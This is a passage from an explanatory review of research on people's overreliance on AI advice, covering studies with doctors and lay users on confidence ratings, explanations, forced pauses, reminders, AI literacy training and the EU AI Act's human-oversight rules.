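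A doctor who judges first can also influence the AI's answer if she shows it her own. In a sample of cases where the doctors went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should write down her diagnosis but not show it to the AI until the AI has given its own.

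Her knowledge will also protect her more if she can check the AI's answer quickly. Anyone can use the free lookup tool that Hicks describes to find out in seconds whether a court case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes careful reading, and perhaps only a lawyer who knows the client would notice that a brief has given up a strong point. Expertise therefore matters most for the mistakes that take longest to check, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify.

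Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot the AI has marked, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Experts also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Hundreds of US hospitals used a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it knew a great deal about sepsis, but Sánchez notes that they saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the system's accuracy across all patients.

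Expertise may also fade if people stop using it. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Sánchez cautions that the patients or other conditions may have changed over those months. If the AI did cause the decline, doctors who rely on it may gradually lose the skill they need to notice what it misses.

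## What helps people match their trust to an AI's reliability?

People match their trust to an AI's reliability best when something shows them which answers to doubt, such as an accurate confidence rating or an explanation they can quickly check. Many other remedies make people more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones. Whether this added scepticism helps depends on how often the AI is right, and several of the experiments used an AI that was wrong half the time.

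### The trade-off test

A remedy for overreliance should stop people from following wrong answers without making them reject just as many right ones. The woman in the earlier example answered 100 two-option questions with an AI that was right on 80 of them. Suppose the AI's answers now come with a warning, and she follows fewer of both the right and the wrong ones.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
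|---|---|---|
| Right answers she follows (of 80) | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong answers she follows (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 17.5% |
| Her score | 80 | 76 |

The warning prevents six of the user's mistakes but causes ten new ones. A researcher who measured only overreliance would miss the new mistakes and call the warning a success.

The same warning would help her with a worse AI. If her rates of following right and wrong answers stayed the same, the warning would raise her score whenever:

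0.30 × share of answers that are wrong > 0.125 × share of answers that are right

This is true if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, the warning would raise her score from about 58 to 66. An experiment with such an AI can therefore make a remedy look good even if the remedy would harm people who use a more accurate AI.

The warning would also be worthwhile with the original AI if following a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

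Trials of remedies have had mixed results. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects on how well people chose when to rely on AI, five negative effects and six cases with no clear effect. The negative effects include those of harder tasks and of a poor first impression of the AI, so they aren't all remedies that backfired. Twenty of the experiments used lay people, so their results may not apply to professionals.

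### Reminders, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the US law school entrance exam and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

One group got the AI's advice alone. A second also got a reminder to verify it. A third got advice with red and pink marking the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth got an argument for the AI's answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

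The table covers exam questions on which people initially disagreed with the AI. The last two columns show estimates of how often people would be right to keep or change their answer if the AI were right in 50% or 80% of these disagreements, assuming they reacted to its advice in the same way.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices if advice is right 50% of the time | Right choices if advice is right 80% of the time |
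|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| Reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and hidden answers would help a little with the less accurate AI but do harm with the more accurate one. Highlighting may also have confused people, since a model can assign a word a low probability only because it could have phrased the sentence differently.

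Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the exam questions. Because the study involved many comparisons, this result could be due to chance. The reminder did not significantly raise exam scores, and people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating could avoid the trade-off by showing people which answers to doubt. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a high, medium or low confidence rating, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the AI right on ten of the puzzles.

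The confidence rating was well calibrated on eight puzzles, which in this study meant it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was badly calibrated on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with well-calibrated ratings and by only 2 points with badly calibrated ones.

By the researchers' measures, bad ratings made people's tendency to follow wrong advice about three times as strong as it was with good ratings, and their tendency to reject right advice more than eleven times as strong.

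A confidence display has to be accurate because people use it to decide what to check. Suppose a man gets 100 answers from an AI, 20 of them wrong, and has time to look up 20. If the display marks 20 answers as doubtful and 14 of those are wrong, he corrects 14 and ends up with 94 right answers. If the marks fall at random, he finds about four mistakes and ends up with about 84 right answers. If the display shows high confidence in every wrong answer, he finds none of them and may trust them more than he would have without the display.

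Calibrated confidence scores aren't enough on their own. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a display that shows "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The good ratings in the experiment were much more informative than a real system's would be, because a high rating always meant the answer was right and a low rating always meant it was wrong. But the same people also saw the reversed ratings and weren't told which were which, so the experiment mainly shows that people follow confident advice and reject hesitant advice, whether or not they should. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the puzzles may also have affected the results.

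Every condition in the experiment included a rating, so it can't show how much a good rating improves on advice without one. The trial of doctors with AI training provides better evidence on this. They did better when they saw ChatGPT's test accuracy and a reliability rating for each recommendation.

People can also misread an accurate confidence rating. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers adjusted a model's well-calibrated confidence to account for how people perceive probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and others in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved decisions. They warn that doing so could be dangerous when the stakes are high, because users can't tell when the stated confidence is misleading.

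### Explanations

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. If an AI says that a train arrives before noon and shows the line from the timetable, a traveller can check the answer in seconds. If it explains to someone why a clause in their contract is invalid, they may have to research the law to check it, and may instead take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier than doing the task.

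Other explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but their accuracy did not improve.

Citations can make even wrong advice more persuasive, although they look easy to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%.

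| | AI answer without a supporting citation | AI answer with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who were wrong at first adopted the AI's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors who were right at first resisted the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The answers with citations may have differed from those without them in other ways. But if the citations caused the differences in results, they would increase accuracy as long as the AI had at least four chances to correct a doctor for every three chances to mislead her.

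For example, suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the AI can correct her in 27 and mislead her in 7. Citations would help her get about 12 more of the 27 right, but she would get 4 more of the 7 wrong. She would be right more often overall, even though she would resist wrong advice much less often.

Some explanations seem to help people choose between answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that quiz teams made 12% more appropriate switches when an AI's explanation referred to specific evidence in the question. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether teams switched. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations, confidence levels and questions from the AI did the most to reduce overreliance on wrong advice, while visual explanations did less.

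### Answering first and forced pauses

A forced pause is meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "time-outs" to prevent hasty diagnoses. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

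A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with one of the three forcing designs. With these designs, accuracy on the pictures the AI got wrong rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right. The three designs worked about equally well.

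Across all the pictures, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time without a forcing design and 57% with one. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the pictures, so these figures imply that accuracy on the pictures it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. That loss roughly offset the gain on the pictures it got wrong.

Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

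Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with, but it doesn't stop them from following wrong advice. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first, yet those who got plain advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer on 56% of the exam questions where they had initially disagreed with it.

Working alone first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write about whether a city should accept a polluter's settlement offer, using documents of varying quality. With only ten minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it near the end or not at all, but with 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to do better.

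People given 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents if they had the chatbot from the start than if they never had it. But the chatbot described the documents accurately in the researchers' tests, so the experiment is better evidence of how well people reasoned than of whether they would catch its mistakes.

Even people who notice a problem may not check it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), some people who relied heavily on wrong answers paused for a long time before writing their next message. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but several discussed their doubts with the chatbot instead of looking elsewhere. One said the chatbot "convinced me". A required verification step, like the one Liao and Sundar tested, addresses this problem more directly than a pause.

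### Looking for reasons the AI may be wrong

Psychologists sometimes advise people to "consider the opposite", which means looking for reasons a judgment might be wrong. This could help someone who would otherwise notice only evidence that supports the AI's answer.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

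People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although they performed worse with them.

The benefit of looking for assumptions is doubtful too. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than people who got no questions. Only 45 people in the assumptions group completed the study, compared with 60 in the group without questions, so dropouts may also have affected the comparison.

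### Training in AI literacy

AI literacy training teaches people how AI works, what it does well and where it fails. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also giving people simple reports on how a model is likely to behave, because 85% accuracy on a technical benchmark means little to most users. These reports could correct the false expectations people form when they judge an AI as they would a person.

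Researchers have mostly tested what people know after training, not whether trainees follow fewer wrong answers from AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of an LLM in training scored higher on AI literacy than a comparison group (an average of 55.2 versus 51.4). But they did not score significantly higher on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence.

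Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evidence for teachers' AI courses comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They trained 87 university and college educators, who built 214 chatbots, and analysed more than 17,000 messages between people and those chatbots. The study shows what educators did with their training, but not whether the training helped them reject wrong answers.

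The trial of doctors who had taken an AI course also can't show whether the course helped them, because the trial had no untrained group. Training that only makes people more suspicious can backfire. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### Costs in time and satisfaction

Waiting 30 seconds before each of 100 AI answers takes 50 minutes. Suppose 20 of the answers are wrong and the wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, as the forcing designs did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The user then follows about three fewer wrong answers, with around 16 minutes of waiting for each one avoided, and may also reject some right ones. Waiting only before the ten answers that matter most would take five minutes.

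Users often dislike being slowed down. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. One required prompts of at least 20 words, one hid its reply after 15 seconds, and one answered only with questions. All six made writing tasks slower and more demanding than an ordinary chatbot did, but people felt more strongly that the finished text was their own.

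In the study by Bo and colleagues, all three remedies made people find the advice less helpful. The hidden answers also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, but on average did not trust the AI or like the system significantly less.

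Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong on the full meal task, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking. It rose from 3% to 6% among other people, which could be due to chance.

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to which remedy works. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated the advice's usefulness at an average of 2.48 out of 4 when the AI expressed high confidence and 1.87 when it expressed low confidence. Whether its confidence was well calibrated made much less difference, with scores of 2.21 and 2.09. Pareek and colleagues add that remedies can reduce people's freedom to use an AI as they wish.

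### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. Under Article 14, companies must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

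These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about AI's risks lowered trust in LLMs for health information by almost half a standard deviation but did not generally make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who already knew more about AI did become more confident, but the confidence ratings don't show whether they made better decisions.

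An overseer who knows about automation bias may still not know which recommendations to reject, and warning people did not help in the experiment with biased autocomplete.

The article's other requirements could help more, especially if companies give overseers reliable information about individual recommendations and enough time to check them. A company could test its safeguards by mixing cases with known answers into the overseers' ordinary work. It would then need to count both the wrong recommendations the overseers accepted and the right ones they rejected.

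### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they improve people's decisions, with the strongest first.

| Remedy | Do people follow fewer wrong answers? | Do they make better decisions overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ratings of individual answers | Yes, if the ratings identify the wrong answers | Yes, in a trial with doctors |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Yes, in five studies | Probably, but other explanations can mislead |
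| Answering first and forced pauses | Often | No clear gain in the original experiment |
| Reminders to verify | Sometimes | Gains on one type of question only |
| Questions about the AI's reasoning | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI literacy training | Rarely tested | Rarely tested |

Reliability ratings come first because of the gain they produced in the trial with doctors who had AI training. But the researchers planted errors in half of the cases, so the gain may be smaller with an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

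Good evidence also supports telling people whether the AI's earlier answers were right, but this is useful mainly where someone can supply the right answers. Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. Presenting the AI as a black box has helped in only one set of experiments, which involved assigning maths problems.

Literacy training is last in the table because few trials have measured its effect on reliance. It could move up if a trial found that trained people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers than untrained people did, without rejecting more of its right ones.
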